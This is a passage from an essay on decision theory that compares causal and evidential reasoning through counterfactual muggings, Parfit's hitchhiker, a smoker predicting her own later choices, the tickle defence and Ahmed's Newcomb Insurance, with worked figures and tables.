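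*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defends CDT. It considers an agent who plays Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the prediction was right. If she thinks the predictor expected her to take one box, CDT recommends taking one box and betting that the prediction was right, even though she knows in advance that she would do better to take both boxes and bet that it was wrong. The paper argues that this does not undermine CDT's motivation, which is to do as well as one can in the present decision. It holds that an agent should treat her future acts like those of another agent. On this view, the agent with the sealed list can regret that her later selves will refuse, but her regret gives her no reason to pay now.

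With a sealed list, she also learns about herself from tails rounds. Receiving $10,000 shows that the predictor expected her to pay in that round. If she trusts the predictor, this is as informative as having watched herself pay. In the two-type model, one such prize raises her probability of being a payer from 0.5 to 0.9. The gap for her next payment then falls from 0.64 to about 0.39.

Finally, the forecasts may be unrelated to her present act. A predictor might decide whom to reward by tossing a second coin. Being disposed to pay would then lose her $50 a round on average and win her nothing, so she should refuse according to both theories. Even excellent forecasts may have no connection with what she does now. If she pays today only because a friend has promised to refund the money, her payment is little evidence of what she would do in rounds where no friend is present, and the gap g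 is close to zero. The $4,950 depends on a link between later conditionals and forecasts, while g measures the link between the present act and later conditionals. EDT gives her a reason to pay only if both links exist.

| How the predictor makes its forecasts | Link between paying now and later prizes | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the agent's record | Causal | Pay | Pay |
| From an examination before the first round | Correlation only | Refuse | Pay, if N × g × 4,950 exceeds 100 |
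| In a way unrelated to her present act | None | Refuse | Refuse |

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A similar problem, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, replaces the coin with a driver. In the version in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009), a driver finds a traveller dying of thirst in the desert and offers to take her to town if she will give him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. Both are entirely selfish, and he is extremely good at reading faces. She would like to promise, but she knows she will have no motive to pay once she is in town. When she says yes, he can tell she is lying, and he drives off.

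*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a reference entry on the problem, sets the price at $1,000 and notes that updateful agents die in the desert under both CDT and EDT. A causal agent foresees that once she is in town, nothing she does could put her back in the desert. An evidential agent foresees that she will already know she is in town, so paying won't give her any new evidence.

Drivers make mistakes, so suppose she has reached town and is free to refuse. An updateful agent keeps her money if she will never need another ride. If she may need one, the earlier calculation applies. Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000, so a later rescue is worth $999,000 after the fare, and later drivers will rescue her only if she would pay. With a gap of 0.01 and a 10 per cent chance of one more emergency, paying now adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 999,000 = $999, which is $1 less than the $1,000 fare. With an 11 per cent chance,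 it adds about $1,099, so under EDT she should pay.

Unlike the mugging victim, the hitchhiker has already learned something about herself, because the driver takes only people he expects to pay. The predictor in the mugging asks everyone whose coin falls heads, so its request reveals nothing about its forecast. Suppose that travellers come in the two types described earlier, with even odds, and that each driver identifies a traveller's type correctly 99 per cent of the time. The rescue then raises her probability of being a payer from 0.5 to 0.99. Her chance of getting a ride in the next emergency is about 99 per cent if she pays now and 91 per cent if she refuses. Without the evidence from the rescue, those chances would have been 89 and 11 per cent, so her payment adds much less evidence than it otherwise would. But a difference of eight percentage points in her chance of survival is worth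 about $80,000 to her, so she should still pay if she has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of another emergency.

Whether she should pay also depends on how the drivers make their forecasts. If they tell one another who has paid, her payment causes later drivers to trust her, so she should pay under CDT as well. If they all judge her by one photograph taken before her first trip, her payment is only evidence of what they see in the photograph, and under CDT she should refuse. If they pick up everyone they meet, neither theory gives her a reason to pay. The ordinary driver who reads faces is a mixed case, because he will look at her after today's payment. If paying makes her a more sincere promiser, part of the benefit is causal.

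### The dispute over one-shot cases

In December 2019 Chris Leong asked on LessWrong why anyone should pay in a counterfactual mugging. He leaned towards paying, but he thought the usual arguments failed. Someone who refuses can agree that she would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had fallen the other way, but deny that this matters now that it hasn't. Leong also thought it circular to argue that payers do better on average, because the average includes the branch whose relevance is in dispute.

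One participant replied that repeated cases are more basic than one-shot ones. Something must have made the agent confident that the coin is fair and the predictor honest, and the easiest explanation is that the agent learned this over a series of similar problems. In a pure one-shot case, the agent has had no chance to learn, so the participant thought any behaviour would be reasonable. An agent that refuses a few times and then settles into paying has made a finite number of mistakes, as learners do, and the only clear error would be to go on refusing for ever.

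Leong answered that an agent can learn about a situation without having been in it. She might watch other people face the predictor, or hear about it from someone who has proved trustworthy, and so understand her first and only mugging perfectly well. He agreed that repeated problems help to explain learning, but he didn't think every problem had to become a repeated one. He already accepted that people should commit to paying in future muggings, but he wanted to understand the present one. If someone faces only one mugging, allowing her to refuse a few times means she never has to pay.

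The participant then asked why an agent who had learned indirectly should think about the problem differently from one who had learned by repetition. In a sense every game is a repeated game, since both agents generalise from similar cases.

Leong seems right that understanding a game doesn't require having played it. But the other side has a point that decisions come from dispositions, and few people have one that applies only to a peculiar coin game. If the agent pays out of a general willingness to keep bargains she would have wanted to make, her payment is evidence about many later choices, including those about rides from strangers. This gives her a forward-looking reason to pay even if no predictor ever returns with a coin. However, the reason depends on her expecting later choices that resemble the present one, so an agent who is sure there won't be any doesn't have it.

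Experience doesn't automatically teach an agent to pay. Each time the coin falls heads, a payer loses $100 and a refuser loses nothing. The payer's benefit comes when the coin falls tails, and she has no choice to make in those rounds. An agent that judges each act only by what immediately follows will therefore learn to refuse. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* looks for an agent that would learn to pay when the coins are independent and would eventually stop paying when the predictor keeps using the same coin. It suggests that such an agent should sooner or later act as if it had updated on any particular fact, but slowly enough to learn what kind of game it is in. The essay leaves open whether updateless reasoning can meet this requirement, starting from beliefs broad enough to learn such games.

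### Where updateful and updateless agents still differ

With many rounds ahead and a reasonable gap, both an updateful follower of EDT and an updateless agent pay. In a single round, only the updateless agent pays. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) models the game as a short program that covers both outcomes of the coin toss, and the agent chooses her response to "heads" by its results in both. Whether she should still reason this way once she knows the outcome is a question about choosing whole policies. Yudkowsky called paying the only consistent answer, arguing that an agent who expects many such problems would change herself into one who pays. That argument, too, relies on later problems, and he admitted that he had no general theory on which an agent should pay when she already knew the coin had fallen heads.

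An updateless agent doesn't always pay, because her choice depends on the beliefs she uses to judge her policies. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* imagines an agent who began with a 50 per cent probability of ending up in a world where lizards richly reward updateful policies. She now knows she is on Earth, but she still gives the lizards' rewards their original weight, so she refuses to pay if those rewards are large enough.

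The two kinds of agent differ in the last round just as they do in a single round. An updateful agent may pay 99 times in a series of 100, but if the coin falls heads in the final round, she refuses because she has nothing left to gain. A predictor that examined her in advance will have foreseen this, so she won't win the prize if the final toss falls tails. If she can foresee it too, she may also lose her reason to pay in earlier rounds.

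The present stakes can also outweigh all the later rounds. Suppose three ordinary rounds remain and the gap is 0.01, so the later rounds contribute $148.50, but the predictor now asks for $5,000, having offered $1 million on tails. An updateful agent refuses. An updateless agent pays, because the bargain was worth $497,500 on average before the toss. Leong described a harsher case, in which the agent must lose a hand because the predictor would have saved her life if the coin had fallen the other way. A few later rounds for ordinary sums would not give an updateful agent enough reason to accept that.

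The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose the predictor asks for the usual $100 but had offered only $50 on tails. Before the toss, the expected loss from paying in this round is $25, so an updateless agent who can choose a separate response for each round refuses. An updateful follower of EDT may pay, if refusing would be evidence that she would also refuse in profitable later rounds. But if she refuses because she has noticed that the terms are bad, her refusal is little evidence of what she would do when they are good. The gap is then close to zero, and she can safely refuse.

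## When the agent can already predict its own later acts

An act can't give the agent evidence of something she already knows. The more she knows about her later choices, the less evidence a good choice today can give her about them, and with enough knowledge the forward-looking reason for making that choice disappears.

### Monterosso's problem

In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, Ainslie (2007) describes a problem he had published earlier with John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on, whether or not she smokes this one, so abstaining seems pointless. In a second version, the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now. The cigarette then seems harmless, so abstaining again seems pointless. When Ainslie asked lecture audiences whether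 the smoker had any incentive to abstain, they answered with a loud no in both versions. He adds that any fixed rate of smoking in between would have the same effect.

The formula for the value of a good act matches the audiences' judgment. The angel's news makes every evidential gap zero, so the only term left in the formula is what the agent gives up by abstaining.

Ainslie concludes that a smoker without an angel abstains to influence her future choices, and that today's choice matters to her as a precedent. But the answers don't show what kind of link between today's choice and later ones she relies on. The angel's words "whatever you do now" rule out any effect of today's cigarette on later ones, and because he tells her what will happen, today's choice gives her no further evidence about it. Both CDT and EDT therefore imply that a smoker who hears the angel has no reason to abstain.

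EDT and CDT could recommend different acts if the angel revealed less. Suppose he tells her that a book already records her later conduct and that nothing she does today will change it, but doesn't tell her what it contains. If the entries reflect her character, abstaining today is still evidence that they are good. In this version of Newcomb's problem, she may abstain under EDT, but she smokes under CDT.

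Ainslie thinks the smoker's reasoning is both diagnostic and causal, because what she expects of herself affects how easy she finds it to abstain. If he is right, a follower of CDT can have the same reason, as long as she will remember what she did today.

### Screening off and the shrinking gap

A known fact *screens off* an act when, given that fact, the act adds no further evidence about something else. If K is what the smoker knows, K screens off today's choice from her choice on a later occasion i when

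P(Gᵢ | G, K) = P(Gᵢ | B, K)

K doesn't have to settle what the agent will do. In the two-type model, where payers pay with probability 0.9 and refusers with probability 0.1, an agent who is certain she is a payer still has a 10 per cent chance of refusing in any later round. But that chance is the same whether she pays or refuses now.

An agent who is almost certain of her type has a small gap. If p is her probability of being a payer, Bayes' rule gives

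g = 0.64 × p × (1 − p) / [(0.1 + 0.8p) × (0.9 − 0.8p)]

The two bracketed terms in the denominator are her probabilities of paying now and of refusing now. In the $100 mugging, being disposed to pay is worth $4,950 per later round. The figures below use this value for an agent who expects exactly one more round.

| Probability of being a payer | Gap | Expected gain in the later round | Net result of paying $100 now |
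|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | $3,168 | +$3,068 |
| 99% | 0.066 | $326 | +$226 |
| 99.9% | 0.007 | $35 | −$65 |

Under EDT, an agent who is 99 per cent sure that she is a payer pays, but one who is 99.9 per cent sure refuses. The break-even point is about 99.7 per cent. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent who gives herself less than about a 0.3 per cent chance of being a payer also refuses.

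More rounds can make up for a smaller gap. The agent who is 99.9 per cent sure should pay if she expects three later rounds, and one who is 99.99 per cent sure should pay if she expects 29.

Confidence alone doesn't close the gap. Suppose the types are more consistent, with payers refusing only once in a thousand times and refusers paying only once in a thousand times. An agent who is 99.9 per cent sure that she is a payer now expects to pay in the later round with probability 0.998. But if she refused today, that refusal would be equally likely to have come from a payer or a refuser, so her probability of being a payer would fall to one half. Her gap is therefore about 0.5, which makes paying today worth nearly $2,500 in the later round. In the original model, payers refuse 10 per cent of the time, so she could dismiss a refusal as a lapse.

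### Which beliefs about oneself are stable

In the original model, the agent refuses at 99.9 per cent because she is so sure that she is the kind of person who pays. But her refusal is evidence against that belief and lowers her probability of being a payer to 99.1 per cent. If the predictor asks again, and she again expects one more round, her gap has grown to about 0.06 and she pays. Paying brings her back to exactly 99.9 per cent, so she refuses the next time. An agent who starts with even odds and always expects one more round pays three times, then refuses, and from then on alternates.

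If she notices the pattern, she can't keep believing in the two types, since neither type alternates. She would have to take paying now as evidence that she will refuse next time. But then she has a reason to refuse every time, and the pattern breaks down too.

An agent who is certain that she will refuse later can stay certain, like the pessimistic smoker who is certain that she will relapse. But if she is certain that she will pay later whatever she does now, her certainty is unstable. Her present choice again makes no difference to how likely she thinks she is to pay later, so she refuses now, which gives her grounds to doubt that she will pay later.

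There is also a stable belief on which she pays. Suppose she thinks that she will keep paying if she pays now but will never pay again if she refuses, and that there is no known last round. The gap is 1, so she pays, and her record matches her belief. Her belief about refusing would also hold up, because if she ever refused, she would become certain of refusing from then on, and that certainty would sustain itself. So she can be confident of paying, provided she doesn't expect to pay later regardless of what she does today. Her belief about refusing is less secure, though, because she has never refused and so has no experience of what she would do afterwards. If she had once refused and then resumed paying, she would have good reason to think that the gap is smaller.

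A pessimistic belief can also serve as an excuse. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) begins with a friend who has come into a large sum of money and, asked about his plans, says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The paper defends using predictions of one's own voluntary conduct when choosing, because people have to allow for the ways they are liable to go wrong. But it distinguishes coping responsibly with an expected failure from merely accepting one's flaws. A smoker who gives her pack away because she expects to weaken seems to be coping. If she smokes today because she expects to smoke tomorrow anyway, she looks more like the gambler. Unlike Monterosso's smoker, who has been told by an angel that she will relapse, an ordinary smoker is predicting something she will be free to refuse.

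### The tickle defence

Screening off first became important in decision theory because some defenders of EDT wanted the theory to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, and Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own mind well enough will learn nothing new from her act.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains the idea with an imaginary tickle. Suppose the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once she has checked her finger, her choice adds no evidence about the box, so even under EDT she should take both boxes. Real agents have no such tickle, but Eells thought they always have a substitute, a proposition describing their own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a *metatickle*.

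Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies the argument to an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless. A gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then bad news, and a simple application of EDT recommends abstaining. Eells replied that the gene can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If T is the proposition that describes them, S is the state of her health and A is her act, then

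P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

Someone who knows that she likes cigarettes already has the bad news that smoking one would otherwise give her, so under EDT she may as well enjoy it.

The same argument applies to the smoker who wants to quit, with her later choices in place of the cancer. Suppose her disposition affects today's choice only through how strongly she craves the cigarette and how much she cares about quitting, and she knows both. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about her disposition, and so none about what she will choose tomorrow. The tickle defence therefore makes EDT agree with CDT by removing her evidential reason to abstain.

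Real smokers probably don't have this much self-knowledge. Eells assumed that the common cause doesn't work by changing the agent's decision rule. But the smoker mainly wants to know whether she acts on her best judgement when a craving is strong, and she may find this out only by seeing what she does. Ainslie reports that people trying to break a bad habit were almost as likely to say no as yes when interviewers asked whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow. This is weak evidence, since he cites his own unpublished data, but it suggests that people learn little from introspection about how their choices are connected.

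### Deliberation that settles at an equilibrium

Eells and Jeffrey didn't explain in detail how an agent acquires the self-knowledge they relied on. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process through which she acquires it. At each moment she gives some probability to taking both boxes, and this probability rises or falls depending on which act currently has the higher evidential expected utility. Skyrms also assumed that as she becomes certain of what she will do, whichever act it is, the difference between the probability of the million given one act and its probability given the other shrinks to zero.

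Suppose she starts undecided. The gap is large, so she moves towards taking one box. She stops just short of certainty, when the gap has fallen to 0.001, because taking one box scores higher only while the gap times $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000. If she became any surer of taking one box, taking both would score higher and she would move back. The other stable end point is certainty that she will take both boxes, which she reaches only if she was nearly certain of it at the start.

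The repeated mugging has the same structure, except that the agent's beliefs change through what she does instead of through thought alone. If there is always one more round to come, an agent who is certain she is a refuser stays certain. If she starts out thinking there is more than a 0.3 per cent chance that she is a payer, that probability moves towards 99.7 per cent and then hovers around it.

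Huttegger questions whether a rational agent should stop deliberating just because two acts currently score the same. As long as her choice seems to be evidence about the box, she could learn more by examining her own attitudes. In his model, the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other throughout deliberation, even when she has no preference between the acts. This makes Skyrms's resting point near one box fragile. She may lean towards one box for a while, but the gap between the probabilities eventually becomes too small to support that leaning, and she ends up certain that she will take both.

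A mugging victim who deliberated this way would end up refusing to pay. With her later acts held fixed, paying always loses her $100, so any process that removes the gap completely leads her to refuse.

Huttegger holds that EDT and CDT still conflict after deliberation when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent. A smoker who doubts that her judgement will govern what she does seems to be such an agent. If so, her evidential reason to abstain can survive any amount of deliberation, because it concerns something that deliberation doesn't reveal.

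Khan found a further limit by applying Huttegger's model to a problem called Death in Damascus. Tereza meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. He will wait in whichever city he has predicted she will be in, and he predicts well. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. Under EDT, she should stay, since she will probably die either way and can at least avoid the journey. Under simple versions of CDT, her preferred choice keeps changing, because as soon as she leans towards one city the other looks safer. Under James Joyce's more elaborate version, her probability of fleeing settles at 0.474.

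In Khan's version of the model, Tereza's two conditional probabilities that Death is in Aleppo, one given that she stays and one given that she flees, approach each other at the same speed. If their initial sum is above 0.9, she becomes certain that she will stay, and if it is below 0.9, that she will flee. If it is exactly 0.9, she keeps whatever probability of fleeing she started with. When Death predicts both choices equally well, the sum is 1, so she stays. She would reach 0.474 only by a very particular route. An agent's act can therefore stop providing any evidence without her doing what a causal decision theorist would recommend. In Newcomb's problem and the mugging, the route doesn't matter because one act is better whatever else is true.

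### Unravelling from a last round

An agent may also predict her later acts by working out what it will be rational for her to do. Suppose she knows that she will play exactly 100 rounds of the mugging with fresh coins. If the predictor asks her for money in round 100, she will have nothing left to gain by paying, so she will refuse. She knows this in round 99. Paying in round 99 therefore can't be evidence that she would pay in round 100, and since no other rounds remain, she refuses in round 99 as well. In round 98 she can foresee both refusals, so she refuses again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so she refuses even in round 1, although her later selves could have won an average of nearly half a million dollars by being disposed to pay.

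The argument requires the agent to know a great deal about herself and her situation. She must know which round is the last. She must be certain that she will refuse in that round because refusing is rational, and in each earlier round she must be certain that she will still reason this way later. She must also remain certain of all this whatever she does now. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, observes that an agent facing a sequence of decisions may have to rely on her own future rationality in this way even when there is no other player.

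The unravelling argument can't start if people don't know which choice will be the last. Ainslie relies on this uncertainty in a game he plays with lecture audiences. He asks each person in turn to say "cooperate", which earns everyone in the room a dime, or "defect", which earns only the speaker a dollar. He announces that he will stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads to more than nine extra dimes from later players. If everyone knew who would play last, none of the last ten players could gain by cooperating, and the players before them could foresee this. The link between choices in this game is causal, because later players hear what earlier ones say, but unravelling works in the same way. Most smokers likewise don't know which cigarette will be the last they have to decide about.

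Removing the known last round doesn't guarantee that the agent will pay, though. Even in an endless series, if she is certain that she will always refuse, that certainty leads her to refuse each time, which confirms it.

What looks like a last round may also be part of a longer series. In another of Ainslie's examples, a film actor has to look terrified in a scene set just before a toboggan run. He can't fake the fear, so he signs up to do the run himself, knowing that he may back out once the crew has shot the scene. If the director might want a second take, backing out would make it hard for the actor to believe in his own intention the next time. Ainslie argues that even if the actor knows there will be no second take, he still has the credibility of his other intentions to lose, including his intentions to face frightening things in general, because backing out would be evidence about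 whether he will carry them out.

The argument can also fail when the agent is unsure about herself, though less reliably. Suppose that in round 99 she gives herself a 1 per cent chance of being a payer in the sense of the two-type model, someone who usually pays even when she has nothing to gain. Her gap is then about 0.066, just as it was at 99 per cent, so she expects to gain $326 from the last round by paying now. But she also knows why she is paying. If she pays only because of this calculation, her payment isn't evidence that she would pay in round 100, when the calculation will favour refusing. Her knowledge of her motive is a metatickle, which screens off her present act from her later one. She therefore has a reason to pay in round 99 only if she is unsure both what she will do in the last round and what is motivating her now.

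### Whether a deliberating agent may assign such probabilities

All of this assumes that an agent may predict her own choices. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding, though both give the agent a view about her future. Someone who predicts that she will lose a game relies on evidence that losing is likely, while someone who decides to lose relies on what she sees as reasons to lose.

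Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that an agent cannot assign any probability to the options she is choosing between. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn shared this view. A weaker and more popular view rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1. One of Spohn's arguments for the stronger view assumes that a person's probabilities show in the odds at which she will bet. Suppose an agent prefers act B to act A by 10 units, and someone offers her a bet on her doing A. If the bet would bring a net gain of 11, she will take it and do A, whether she stakes 1 to get back 12 or stakes 1,000 to get back 1,011. Normally, even someone who thinks A improbable might take the first bet, while only someone nearly certain of A would take the second. Since the agent would take either, her willingness to bet reveals no probability.

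Rabinowicz replies that the connection between probabilities and betting may not be that tight. He also thinks that EDT could survive the ban on act probabilities, since an agent might still have probabilities for outcomes given acts. But when each act is evidence about the other, these conditional probabilities can determine the probabilities of the acts themselves. Suppose an agent in the two-type model accepts that she would pay later with probability 0.82 if she paid now and 0.18 if she refused, and that the same figures hold for her paying now given what she does later. These four numbers are consistent only if her probability of paying now is 0.5.

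In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi answers that he and Spohn claimed that unconditional probabilities for one's options play no useful role in deliberation. He says they never called such probabilities incoherent without further assumptions. Other philosophers reject the ban on these probabilities outright. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova describes Alan Hájek's argument that the ban conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory.

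For the smoker, the scope of the ban matters more than whether it is correct. According to Rabinowicz, most defenders of the ban apply it only to the present choice. Levi thinks an agent can assign probabilities to options she will face later.

Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne build on predictions of this kind in *Self-Prediction and Self-Control* (2018), a chapter in Bermúdez's collection. Richard Pettigrew reports in his review of the collection that they find resolute choice too narrow, because it applies only to people with perfect self-control. They also reject the sophisticated chooser's assumption that she will certainly follow her later preferences, since people sometimes resist temptation. They propose that an agent treat her later choices like any other future events and allow for her uncertainty about them.

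The smoker with a pack in the evening illustrates the difference. A smoke-free morning is worth 10 to her, giving the pack to a neighbour is worth 8, and smoking in the morning is worth 3. If r is the probability that she will abstain with the pack in reach, keeping it is worth 10r + 3(1 − r). She should keep it if r is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). The sophisticated chooser in the original example had r = 0, and a perfectly resolute one has r = 1.

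Today's conduct can also change r. Suppose that r is 0.75 if the smoker abstains this afternoon and 0.55 if she smokes, and that the difference is purely evidential. If she had to keep the pack overnight, abstaining this afternoon would be worth 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 more to her under EDT, before she subtracts the pleasure of the cigarette. But she can give the pack away. If she abstains this afternoon, she will keep it and expect 8.25. If she smokes, she will give it away and get 8. This option reduces the advantage of abstaining from 1.4 to 0.25, because an agent who foresees a likely lapse can protect herself against it.

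## Whether evidence about a later act is a reason to act now

Few smokers know themselves so well that today's choice would tell them nothing new about their later choices. Suppose that abstaining today would be evidence that a smoker will abstain on later days, but wouldn't affect whether they do. On EDT this evidence is a reason to abstain today, and on CDT it isn't.

### Paying for good news

According to the causalist, a smoker who abstains now only because this is evidence that she will abstain later gives up a pleasure and gets only good news in return. She would have been just as likely to abstain later if she had smoked now. Weirich (2015), in his review of Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as between efficacy and auspiciousness, or between aiming for good effects and aiming for good news. Michael Bratman has raised a similar objection to personal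 rules, under which people treat a present choice as a precedent for later ones.

The two-type model shows why neither side finds the other persuasive. With the earlier figures for today's cigarette and the ten later days, the average totals are:

| | Abstains today | Smokes today |
|---|---|---|
| Payers | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Refusers | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both types together | 5.56 | 1.44 |

The causalist compares the acts within each type. The smoker is already either a payer or a refuser, and in both cases she does better by 1 if she smokes. The evidentialist points to the bottom row, which shows that people who abstain today end up far better off on average. The smoker doesn't know which of the upper rows describes her.

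Smoking is right by the principle of dominance if it is better in both rows, but Weirich reports that the two sides disagree about when this principle applies. Ahmed, who defends EDT, thinks it applies only if the act is no evidence about which row the agent is in. Causalists think it applies whenever the act has no influence on the row. Each side therefore has a version of dominance that supports its own verdict.

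Evidentialists also point out that people who follow their advice end up richer, and they make the same point about Newcomb's problem. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) accepts that a theory should be judged by how well its followers do, but denies that this vindicates EDT, because EDT's success in Newcomb problems doesn't generalise.

### Whether it matters that the later acts are future and her own

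In Newcomb's problem, the money is already in the box or not, but nothing has yet settled what the smoker will do tomorrow. It may therefore seem more natural in the smoker's case to count the evidence that today's choice gives about tomorrow's as a reason to act now.

The timing makes no difference in CDT, where only causal influence matters. A second coin toss lies in the future, and the first toss still has no effect on it. But timing does weaken one argument for the causalist's position. The friend who looks into the opaque box always advises taking both boxes, but no friend can look at tomorrow's choice. The causalist has to say instead that the smoker's chance of abstaining tomorrow would be the same whatever she did today. That is enough for CDT, but it is a claim about how she would behave in two different situations, which is harder to check than the contents of a box.

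Ahmed argues that evidence can guide a choice even when it concerns the past. In a case he calls Betting on the Past, Alice is confident that her choice is free but that earlier events determine it. She must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. If Alice takes the second bet, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes the first, P is false and she loses $1. Ahmed thinks she should obviously take the second. CDT recommends the first, because it pays $9 more whether or not P is true.

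Anyone who agrees with Ahmed about Alice has little reason to object when the smoker uses evidence about her own future. A causalist who recommends the first bet won't be persuaded by the smoker's evidence either. Their disagreement doesn't seem to depend on whether the evidence is about the past or the future.

It might matter more that the later acts are the smoker's own. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes never gets a chance to put the money in, but the smoker will be able to abstain tomorrow. A causalist can therefore tell her to enjoy today's cigarette and abstain tomorrow. But she can't do tomorrow's abstaining today, and her estimate of how likely she is to abstain already allows for the fact that she will be free to. In this respect, her later self is no different from a friend who is also free to abstain and often doesn't.

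A purely evidential link between two acts is rare when the same person performs both. She will remember what she did today, and the memory may encourage or discourage the later act. Many people who feel that today's choice matters for tomorrow may be responding to causal effects like this, so the feeling is poor evidence for evidential decision theory.

### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed also argues that CDT goes wrong when one agent makes two choices in a row. His example, Newcomb Insurance, begins with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 only if the predictor forecast that the agent would take one box. Before she sees what is inside, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

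| Pair of acts | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, then bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated chooser considers the bet first. If she thinks the predictor is more than 75 per cent reliable, she should bet that the forecast was right, whichever boxes she took. Given that she will bet this way, under CDT she should take one box if she is confident that the predictor expected her to, because she expects $125 from one box and only $25 from both. If she is confident that it expected her to take both, she should take both, because she expects to gain $25 that way and to lose $75 by taking one.

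Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong pays $50 more than taking one box and betting that it was right. Likewise, taking one box and betting that it was wrong pays $50 more than taking both and betting that it was right. CDT leads her to one of the two worse pairs, even though she can work this out before she starts.

Ahmed uses this against the simplest argument for taking both boxes in the original problem, which is that an agent who takes one box could have had $1,000 more. The argument relies on the principle that an agent should not choose an act if they know that some identifiable alternative would have left them better off. He thinks that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences of acts, and CDT violates it for sequences.

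A follower of EDT doesn't satisfy the principle for sequences either. She takes one box and bets that the forecast was right, and that pair is also $50 worse than its opposite in both columns. But she nearly always leaves with $125, and she never relied on the principle. Newcomb Insurance therefore challenges causalists to explain why an argument they find decisive for one choice has no force for two, but it isn't a case in which following EDT leads to the better pair.

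In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) argues that it is possible to construct problems in which a follower of CDT is guaranteed to lose, because CDT treats the evidence from her act differently once she has chosen. While she is choosing, CDT ignores what the act indicates about things it doesn't affect, but after she has acted, that evidence bears on her next decision.

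The smoker can get into a similar position without a predictor. Suppose she must decide this afternoon whether to smoke a cigarette and this evening whether to give her pack away, with the same values as before (10 for a smoke-free morning, 3 for smoking and 8 for giving the pack away). In the two-type model, if she abstains this afternoon, she will think herself 82 per cent likely to abstain tomorrow and will keep the pack. If she smokes this afternoon, she will put that chance at 18 per cent and give the pack away.

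Under CDT, while she is undecided, she forecasts a 50 per cent chance of abstaining tomorrow whether she smokes or abstains this afternoon. On that forecast, abstaining leads her to keep the pack, which is worth 6.5, and smoking leads her to give it away, which is worth 8. So she has a causal reason to smoke this afternoon, apart from the pleasure, because smoking would frighten her into giving the pack away. Under EDT, abstaining and then keeping the pack is worth 8.74, which is 0.74 more than smoking and then giving it away, before she counts the pleasure.

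The causal reasoning is odd because she plans around a later judgement that she currently regards as a mistake. If she abstains, she will be more confident this evening than she thinks she should be now, although the only thing she will have learned in between is what she chose.

### The later self as another agent

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the agent should treat her later bet like someone else's act, because she doesn't control it now. He compares her case to a prisoner's dilemma in which both people defect. Each would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone, so neither made a mistake.

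Weirich gives a similar reply. An agent has direct control over her present options but only indirect control over a sequence of choices. On his view, a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational, and it needn't be better than every other sequence.

This seems a good answer to Ahmed's challenge. Causalists object to taking one box because the agent could have taken the other box too, there and then, whereas she can't make tomorrow's bet today. But the answer doesn't show that the smoker should ignore what today's choice indicates about tomorrow's. Evidentialists also agree that a psychological twin in another cell is a different agent, beyond one's control, and they still treat cooperating as a reason to expect that the twin cooperates, so comparing the smoker's later self to another agent doesn't settle the disagreement between evidentialists and causalists.

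Schwarz also asks when an agent's acts should match the plan she would choose in advance. He calls a plan rationally choosable if she could rationally pick it from among all the plans, and rationally implementable if at each point she could rationally do what it prescribes. The two differ in Newcomb Insurance, even though it appears that her basic desires stay the same, she revises her beliefs in the standard way, and she knows that she will go on doing so and choosing rationally. According to Schwarz, this is because choosing a plan assumes control over both acts at once. She lacks that control because the boxes and the bet come one after the other. If they came at the same moment, she would have it, and the table above would describe her choice correctly.

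Being able to choose a whole plan at once can even leave her worse off than making each choice separately. In a variant from Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, she may also let a coin decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor foresees that she will toss the coin but not how it lands. If she could choose a whole plan, the only one she could settle on without wanting to change her mind would be to toss the coin and bet that the forecast was wrong. She would then get $75 on average, since the box is as likely to be empty as full. If she makes the choices separately, she can settle on one box, expect the predictor to have foreseen it, and leave with $125. This assumes Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, on which an agent should pick the best of the decisions that still look right once she is confident she will make them.

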